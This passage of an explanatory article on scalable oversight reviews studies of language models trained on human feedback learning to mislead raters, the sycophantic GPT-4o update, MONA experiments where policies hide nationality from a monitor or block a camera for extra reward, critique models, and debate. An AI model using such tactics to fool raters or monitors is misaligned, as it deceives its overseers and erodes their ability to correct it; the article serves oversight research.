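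The researchers then asked people to judge each policy's answers to 250 questions, without telling them whether an answer was written before or after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

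| Training | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three tasks. The false positive rates come only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per task. Each rate is therefore uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the increases are much larger than chance would explain.

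The first row also suggests that, after training, raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose that half of the policy's answers were right, as they would be if it guessed between two options, and that the false positive rate applies to all its wrong answers. Then raters accepted about 55% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones before training, and about 48% and 65% afterwards.

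The raters didn't put less effort into judging the trained policy's work. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the policy was trained, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people.

The trained policies had become better at presenting wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented statistics that raters found convincing and argued for only one conclusion, whereas the original policy had sometimes argued for both. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code with few separate functions, so students resorted to running tests. One such program passed all four tests a student had written, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for that problem.

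As a control, the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead. These policies gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the cause.

Planted flaws may also differ from the flaws that training against the raters produces. Earlier researchers built a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, that almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen's team adapted the probe to programs from their own trained policy, it did little better than guessing.

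### Did ordinary training cause this?

Wen and colleagues described their setup as a standard training pipeline, and other researchers often cited it as evidence that ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

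*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that, during reinforcement learning on the reading task, the code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length. In nearly nine cases out of ten, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to be right more often and the reward model can't detect wrong answers, so training can only make the answers sound more convincing.

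The three researchers reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then showed both models the full story, switched to a newer policy, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but the reward hacking did not come back, so it must have depended on the older model or the original prompts as well as on the missing text.

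Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters have no time to check long documents, and that developers with less computing power often shorten their inputs too. But the original paper did not mention the limits, so readers would have thought the setup was more ordinary than it was.

The reading results are best understood as measuring what happens when the scoring cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. The policy then learned to fool real people who could see the story, which is still worth knowing, but this is poor evidence of how much a well-run training process would mislead raters. The programming experiment is stronger. Its code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. None of the critics repeated the human ratings for either task.

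*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording and literally true but misleading statements. This experiment measured the language of the answers, but not how often evaluators accepted a wrong one.

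The same before-and-after test applies to automated judges and to raters who get help such as written critiques. An automated judge's accuracy before training can be just as misleading as a human rater's. In both cases, the developer has to measure the whole scoring setup after a policy has had the chance to adapt to it.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose raters judge $n$ wrong outputs and reject all of them. If their true false positive rate were $p$, the probability of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

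$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 clean trials show that the rate is below 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%.

Only wrong outputs count when measuring how often raters are fooled. If raters judge 3,000 outputs, 5% of which are wrong, they have 150 chances to be fooled. Catching all 150 wrong outputs shows only that the rate is below 2%.

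The trials also have to be independent. If ten raters each judge the same 300 wrong answers, there are 3,000 judgements but only 300 chances for a shared false belief to appear. If no rater is fooled, the result shows that fewer than 1% of such answers fool raters in general, a bound ten times weaker than 3,000 independent judgements would give.

The developer also needs a bound for each group of situations that the policy can tell apart. Showing that the rate is below 1% in each of 20 topics takes 300 clean trials per topic, or 6,000 altogether. Being 95% confident about all 20 topics at once takes about 12,000.

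Wen's students had ten minutes for each program. At that pace, 3,000 judgements would take 500 hours. Recchia's freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and at that rate the judgements would cost $52,500. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 judgements, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. That is the entire rating budget in the earlier example of a developer choosing between quick and slow ratings.

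### Cases that the sample misses

The bound applies only to outputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. An answer that the policy gives once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 trials. If raters rate that answer very highly, training will make it common.

Training multiplies the bound by the coverage factor $C$ from the earlier guarantee. In the five-answer example, training made the false answer 92 times as likely, which would turn a bound of 0.1% into about 9%.

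In the study of faked evidence, people recognised 93% of the fakes made by one image generator but only 48.5% of those made by another. They would have missed about 35% of the fakes if all six generators had been equally common. Someone trying to fool them would use the hardest generator every time and succeed about 51% of the time.

A developer should also have people or models search for outputs that fool the raters, and record how much searching it takes to find one. Even then, a more capable policy may find outputs that the searchers missed.

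The method does not work for questions without checkable answers, because counting how often raters wrongly accept outputs requires knowing which outputs are wrong. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this difficulty is inherent, because the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate.

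Partial knowledge can help in some of these cases. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy on questions too broad for any single expert, using labels that only identify a wrong answer. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert can rule out one wrong option, chosen at random, without knowing which option is right. A wrong answer will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if 5% of a model's answers match, about 15% are wrong.

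This still requires an expert who can rule something out with certainty, and on many questions in policy or economics, experts disagree about what can be ruled out. Testing raters on the checkable questions in those fields may not show how well they do on the rest, because a policy that can tell the two kinds apart would have an incentive to be honest on the checkable questions and persuasive on the others.

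## Helping human raters judge better

Once a developer knows how often outputs fool its raters, it can try to lower that rate. The simplest methods are to hire different raters or give them more time. Other methods change when raters judge or what they judge, and the most elaborate give each rater a model that searches the outputs for flaws.

### Better-informed and slower raters

Cotra's series of judges, from schoolchildren to progressively older groups, is a way to get more use out of a small number of experts. If it works, a lie would earn reward only if the best-informed group would believe it. If that group were astronomers, the model would stop repeating the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, even to people who believe it.

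But a capable model could still exploit errors shared by the people at the top of the ladder. Cotra adds in her appendices on Cold Takes that these can be errors about what makes a good argument as well as errors of fact. Medieval scholars who settled disputes by scripture would have favoured scriptural justifications, so requiring Alex to justify its answers to them would not have helped.

Using better-informed raters can still prevent many errors. Published estimates of expert performance in the 2022 sandwiching experiment suggest that experts would have made about three-quarters fewer errors than unaided participants on the exam questions and nearly nine-tenths fewer on the reading task. These averages don't show whether the experts' remaining errors were scattered slips or came from shared beliefs that a policy could exploit.

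It takes fewer resources to ask the model to answer as a very wise and well-informed person would. Cotra expects this to improve some answers, but she thinks that if ordinary people still score them, a capable model would act the way those people imagine a wise person acts.

Giving raters more time has limits too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed programs containing deliberately inserted bugs. At the median, reviewers had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the reviewers made too few comments, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge of particular software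 libraries and the bugs were difficult. More time would mainly help reviewers make more comments. In Recchia's study, people who researched each of GPT-4's answers for about 20 minutes ended up no more accurate than GPT-4.

More time should help most when raters take shortcuts because they are rushed. The students in Wen's study had ten minutes per program and usually judged it by two or three simple tests. With an hour per program, they could have written a thorough set of tests, which would have removed a systematic error that most of them shared.

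### Mixing raters so that errors cancel

A developer can also hire raters who make different mistakes. Cotra compares this to an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow, and the agent learned to look for yellow objects. If the gems had been many colours, it would probably have learned to look for the shape instead. Similarly, a model scored only by Magma's software engineers might learn their blind spots, whereas honesty might be the only thing a wide mix of raters all reward.

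Taking a majority vote makes errors rarer when a minority of raters share them, but more frequent when most raters do. Suppose 30% of raters are wrong about some question and the developer takes the majority verdict of 11 raters chosen at random. That verdict will be wrong only about 8% of the time. If 70% of raters are wrong, as in the Great Wall example, it will be wrong about 92% of the time.

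Opposite biases cancel more reliably. Suppose a politically slanted answer scores one point more than a neutral one with raters who share its slant, and one point less with raters who oppose it. If the two groups are equally large and the policy cannot predict which group the rater belongs to, slanting the answer gains nothing on average. If the policy can predict the rater's politics correctly 60% of the time, it gains $0.6-0.4=0.2$ points per answer by slanting each answer to match its prediction.

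Cotra gives four reasons why a capable model would still have chances to deceive a mixed group of raters:

- It could pick up cues about what kind of person will probably score it.
- It could also learn to tell the strange episodes that developers add for variety from ordinary ones.
- Some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.
- Some deceptions would come to light only after a more careful investigation than any of the raters would bother to make.

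She also thinks variety could make matters worse. In a narrow set of tasks, a model can do well by following simple habits, and a developer might be able to choose the tasks so that honesty is one of those habits. If every episode is different, figuring out how to score well in each one may work better than any habit, in which case training strengthens that ability.

### Users as raters: the GPT-4o update

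The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that even a huge and varied group of raters can share a bias. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Their biases must have varied widely, but enough of them liked agreement that their thumbs-up clicks probably favoured agreeable answers, which is Cotra's point about flattery. The users were also on the bottom rung of her ladder, because each scored the answer to their own question.

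OpenAI's trial with a small group of users had the same weakness, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. Some expert testers had doubts, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

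OpenAI first made a quick fix to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and then restored the previous version. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.

The case shows that an exploitable error can be a slight preference for agreement rather than a rare false belief. Spread across a very large number of conversations, that preference provides the kind of small but constant gain that Cotra expected in nearly every complex episode. Better raters of the same answers could have corrected some of it. But OpenAI first attributed the problem to a different fault, its overreliance on short-term feedback, and said it would revise how it collects feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

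### Judging once the consequences are known

Someone who rates advice as soon as it is given has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper can't. After the shopper decides, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this before scoring the conversation.

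The researchers used a score they call true utility to measure how well the advice served the shopper. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,000 when an \$800 set was suitable scores 0.8.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, but none of those on sale has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the shopper buys nothing. If it falsely says that one has 8K, the shopper buys it and leaves happy, expecting a utility of up to 1 but actually getting −1. Shoppers who rate the chatbot immediately will therefore tend to favour the lie, while those who rate it after learning the outcome will tend to favour honesty.

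The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly shows the set working as promised in a share $s$ of cases, and the rater gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, the lie earns on average

$$-(1-s)+s=2s-1$$

This is below zero, the score for buying nothing, whenever the simulation is right more than half the time. The simulating model is also never shown the chatbot's sales talk, so the sales talk can't improve the simulated outcome. However, a simulation can have systematic errors. If it always credits one brand with features that the brand lacks, a policy can learn to recommend that brand.

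Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings made after simulated outcomes. They then recruited 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
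| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The difference in immediate satisfaction could easily be due to chance. A developer who looked only at that row would have judged the two chatbots equally good, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between immediate satisfaction and true utility for users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

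Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and chose which conversations it preferred, so training used no human ratings. The study therefore shows that judging later can correct a model's overoptimistic ratings, and that people benefit from the result. It is weaker evidence of how much judging later would improve human ratings.

The method removes errors that raters can recognize once they see the outcome. It helps less with harms that appear years later or that nobody traces back to the advice. In the human study, participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. They couldn't discover that a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, so a policy could still exploit that error.

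### Rewarding steps instead of results

In a task with many steps, an early step can affect how outcomes look later, so waiting for the outcome can cause its own problems. Cotra suggested telling raters to reward a model mostly or entirely for following honest procedures. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

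Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each step according to its own reward and everything that follows, whereas MONA strengthens it only according to a judgement made at that step. For a task with $T$ steps, the quantities to maximise when choosing step $i$ are

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T\right]\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, its estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually happens. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

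In one MONA experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Another model scores each test for correctness but ignores whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set both score 0.9, and the model's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the test and program scores, giving 1.5 for the thorough set and 1.9 for the trivial one, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step using only the test score, which is 0.9 for both sets, so it favours neither.

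The real results followed this pattern. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scores, and both models tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it, because it had learned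 to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with \$355 a year left after expenses described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary warned about her lack of disposable income. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's performance.

The monitor had less effect than one might expect. When the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, the model still hid it. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

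These tricks require two steps that work together, and MONA removes the incentive to set up an error for later. It does nothing about tricks that need only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as an example. A policy trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step, so it can still learn to exploit rater errors with a single convincing output. The developer also has to choose steps small enough for raters to judge, which gets harder as models become able to do more in one step.

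The developer also has to avoid basing approval on outcomes. When the team based approval on the loan decision that a separate, unchanging model made from the policy's summary, the policy soon learned to hide hints of nationality in its tone again, because the unchanging model responded to them.

Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection to judging by outcomes, and they name Liang's method specifically. They think it will be safer for future superhuman models if raters judge steps in advance and developers tackle single-step tricks in other ways. Which approach is better depends on whether the policy can influence the outcome that raters see. A shopping chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the outcome is good evidence about its honesty. When a model writes its own tests, passing them is weaker evidence, because the model can make the tests easy to pass.

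MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that top players thought was a blunder until they saw how the game went. Training with MONA would probably not have led to that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, partly because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

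Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when approval comes from an imperfect source. He used Farquhar's third experiment, a small grid in which a policy has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the policy can block the camera and push in two boxes for twice the reward. Heath confirmed from the original project's published data that the policy used this trick in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA training, which led it to behave as intended in 99.9% of games.

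Heath then replaced the perfect approval used in that comparison with small learned models that estimated how likely each step was to lead to intended behaviour or to the trick. His best version never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He notes that a policy that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

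### Critiques written by a model

None of these methods helps a rater find a flaw that is hard to see. A critique model is meant to do this by reading the question and the answer and writing down what is wrong with the answer. The method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A rater might miss a security hole when reading a long program, but could confirm it in a few minutes once told where it is.

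Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on human-written summaries and human critiques of summaries. The summaries answered questions about one aspect of a text, such as its setting. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

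People asked to find flaws found about 50% more when they could see the model's critiques. When summaries were deliberately written to mislead, each with a particular flaw in mind, raters who saw critiques also found that flaw 50% more often. This test is closer to the problem of deception, but the value of the improvement depends on how often raters find such flaws without help. If they found 20% of them unaided, a 50% increase would bring them to 30%, and they would still miss most of the misleading answers.

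Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though their answers were harder to criticise. This is encouraging, because a critic that fell behind the model it checks would soon be useless. But the team also compared how well each model could detect flaws in answers with how well it could explain them, and explaining did not clearly catch up with detecting as models grew. The same model learned to write both the answers and the critiques, so the critic should have had access to whatever the answering model knew. It could still fail to explain a flaw it could detect, and a policy that misleads raters would benefit from that failure.

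OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, by reinforcement learning on human ratings of its critiques. This brings back the original problem, since raters may prefer a critique that sounds impressive to one that is correct. To address this, McAleese and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, describe each one, and try to make sure that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs, knowing what a good critique should find. When the researchers trained critics on unaltered programs instead, raters agreed less about the critiques and the critics were worse.

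Raters preferred a model's critique to a human reviewer's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and earlier raters had caught. This gap is a reason for caution about results on planted bugs, though those bugs were also harder to spot and usually more severe. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that raters had scored as flawless, so some of those scores had rewarded mistakes. Most of these examples weren't about code.

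Critics also invent flaws. Longer critiques tend to catch more real problems but contain more false or trivial ones, so the researchers generated 28 partial or complete critiques for each answer and chose between them by

$$\text{reward model's score}+m\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

The developer sets $m$. Suppose a short critique of two passages scores 2.0 and a longer one of four passages scores 1.6. With $m=0.1$ the short one wins 2.2 to 2.0, and with $m=0.3$ the long one wins 2.8 to 2.6. Raising $m$ therefore makes the criticism more thorough but also produces more invented flaws.

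How thorough a critic should be depends on how often answers are bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. A thorough critic catches 40 of them but also reports a serious bug in 190 of the 950 good programs, so only 17% of the programs it flags are bad. A cautious critic catches 25 and wrongly flags 19, so 57% of the programs it flags are bad. Raters who believed the thorough critic without checking would reject a fifth of the good programs, which is too many if bugs also carry a heavy penalty.

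Raters who check an AI critic's claims can do better than raters or the critic alone. In McAleese's study, contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working without help, and invented fewer flaws than CriticGPT did. The contractors who edited critiques often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

Litvak and others tested AI reviewers of scientific papers in 2026 and found that they also missed some errors and reported others that weren't there. Developers could use another model to criticise the critiques, and Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge whether a critique was valid. Having two models argue before a judge extends this idea.

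Critics help raters catch flaws they would otherwise overlook, but some flaws get past both. If raters miss 60% of flaws and the critic misses 30%, together they miss 18% if their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% if raters also miss every flaw the critic misses. A policy trained against the pair has an incentive to produce more of the flaws that both miss. Neither Saunders's team nor McAleese's trained an answering policy against raters with critics, so their results don't show how well critics help under that pressure.

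### When help makes raters check less

People may look for flaws less carefully when a model points out flaws for them. In Saunders's experiment, raters who saw a model's critiques took about as many flaws from them as unaided raters found on their own. They reported only about 50% more flaws in total, so they must have contributed roughly half as many of their own as unaided raters did. Some of this drop is harmless, because the model will have pointed out flaws that they would have found anyway. But if raters come to rely on the model, the flaws it misses will get less attention.

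*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. It describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions also stop paying close attention to them. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents tend to trust that an agent will follow its plan, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

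In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more work an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets, and so the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. Similarly, a rater who has relied on a critic for a year may be worse at finding bugs than one who never had a critic.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired people approve fluent, confident, easily skimmed plans, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will produce more such plans, which will encourage people to check even less. This differs from exploiting a false belief, because a policy can't usually give all its raters a new false belief but can make them inattentive through the length and style of its outputs. A policy that learned to do this would be creating the errors it exploits.

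Mitchell and colleagues review existing work and argue for a position, but they report no new experiments. Much of their evidence concerns people using AI agents for their own work, who have different incentives from paid raters. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results, and reply that judging a document is much easier than following an agent's many steps as they happen. Recchia's results support their concern about raters.

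One remedy is to have raters record a verdict before they see the model's. This prevents anchoring and shows how often the model's help changes their minds. It also requires paying for a full unaided review each time, so the help can make ratings more accurate but not cheaper. Raters may also dislike it, because some early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

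Another remedy is to plant known errors in raters' ordinary work and give anyone who misses too many a break, a different task or more training. Doing this reliably takes many ratings. Suppose the developer wants to tell a rater who catches 80% of errors from one whose attention has slipped and who catches 50%. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 14, the developer will misjudge each kind of rater less than 10% of the time. But if only one output in 50 contains a planted error, so that the errors remain a surprise, the rater has to judge 1,000 outputs to encounter all 20. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, and the policy will be learning from the rater's scores throughout.

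## Using debate between models to inform the judge

Saunders's and McAleese's teams trained critics, but those critics never faced a policy that had learned to get past them. In debate, both sides learn against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other in front of a judge, so that a model trying to mislead the judge has an equally capable opponent with a reason to expose it.

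### How a debate works

1. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, receives a question that is hard to answer reliably alone.
2. One model argues for an answer. Another argues for a different answer, or argues that the first is wrong.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and each can reply to what the other has written.
4. The judge picks a winner.
5. Training reinforces the winner's statements and discourages the loser's.

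Usually the same model plays both sides, which researchers call self-play, so the two sides improve together.

The proposal depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one debater claims that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Its opponent can reply that the wall is only a few metres wide, so seeing it from there would be like seeing a human hair from about five kilometres away. A judge who grew up believing the claim, and would otherwise have accepted it, can check the arithmetic and side with the honest debater.

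Debate can also spare the judge from reading a whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. The opposing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function to defend it, and the opponent objects to a single step, which relies on an outside software library. They then disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, and a person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the change.

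If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 rounds can narrow a million steps to one. The judge sees only one path through a large tree of possible arguments, but strong debaters choose that path to attack each other's weakest points. The result is therefore evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go is evidence about which player is stronger. Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can decide problems much harder than it could solve alone.

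### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters don't play perfectly. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

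Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. As proof, it divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

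Nine of those claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, it has challenged a true claim and loses. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides the range that claim covers into ten more claims. After three rounds, the honest debater has only a one in a thousand chance of having guessed right every time.

The judge can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by siding with a debater who claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. Obfuscated arguments would therefore leave the kind of exploitable error that accurate scoring is meant to remove, even if both debaters were equally capable.

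### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen's team earlier avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses most of the saving. Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the saving because it doesn't require finding the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

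In the example, the estimator can run the quick test, so it starts by giving a very low probability that the number is prime. It then gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise. Its average gain is zero, and it can't do better because neither model has located the factor. If the number were prime and the prover could show that each range contained no factor, 90% would be too low every time, and the prover would gain 0.1 on every bet.

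The guarantee that honesty wins has two main assumptions. One is that an honest prover can answer every subclaim that comes up. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, an argument is $\rho$-stable when

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\leq\rho\,\delta$$

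If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. So $\rho=4$, and a 1% doubt about each study leads to at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. For an argument with 20 steps that must all hold, $\rho=20$, and the same doubt about each step could lead to a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Rejecting such claims would also teach a policy to avoid questions that only a long chain of reasoning can settle. When the theorem's assumptions hold, the developer can set the error rate as low as they like, but the estimator's allowance of computing power grows with the inverse square of that rate. The first version of the main theorem contained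 a mistake, which the 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models with this protocol, on questions about the QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what training can learn, and say that their result doesn't refute the theory. Their main model had only 1 billion parameters, and even the largest had 8 billion, so it's unclear whether the protocol is at fault or the models were too weak to take part in it.

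### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Most trials compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary human feedback, where raters see only the policy's own output. In many of these trials, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews the early experiments and attributes many of the human judges' errors under consultancy to consultants that obscured the relevant evidence.

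Parrish's team ran the first experiments on QuALITY in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. Michael's team in 2023 and Khan's in 2024 hid the story from the judge. In 2024, Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on maths, code, logic and images, without hiding the task.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate with judges who could see the whole task. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as well as models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a policy to solve maths problems.

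| Trial | Judge | Task | Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | People | Story questions, one or two turns | No debate | No significant gain |
| Michael, 2023 | People who couldn't read the story | Story questions | Consultancy | Higher with human debaters, but not with GPT-4 |
| Khan, 2024 | Weaker models that couldn't read the story | Story questions | Consultancy | Higher, and higher still with more persuasive debaters |
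| Kenton, 2024 | Weaker models | Maths, code, logic, images | Consultancy, and the judge answering alone | Slightly above consultancy, not consistently above the judge alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Model that saw only quotations | Story questions | Consultancy | Rose as debaters improved, but not under consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Weaker models | Code and logic puzzles | Consultancy | 7 to 16 points higher (macro-F1) for three pairs of models, unchanged for two |
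| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | Claims about science and technology | Judges' beliefs before the debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Same | Same | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same | Same | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Competition maths | Training on the judge alone | Trained policy right 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% |

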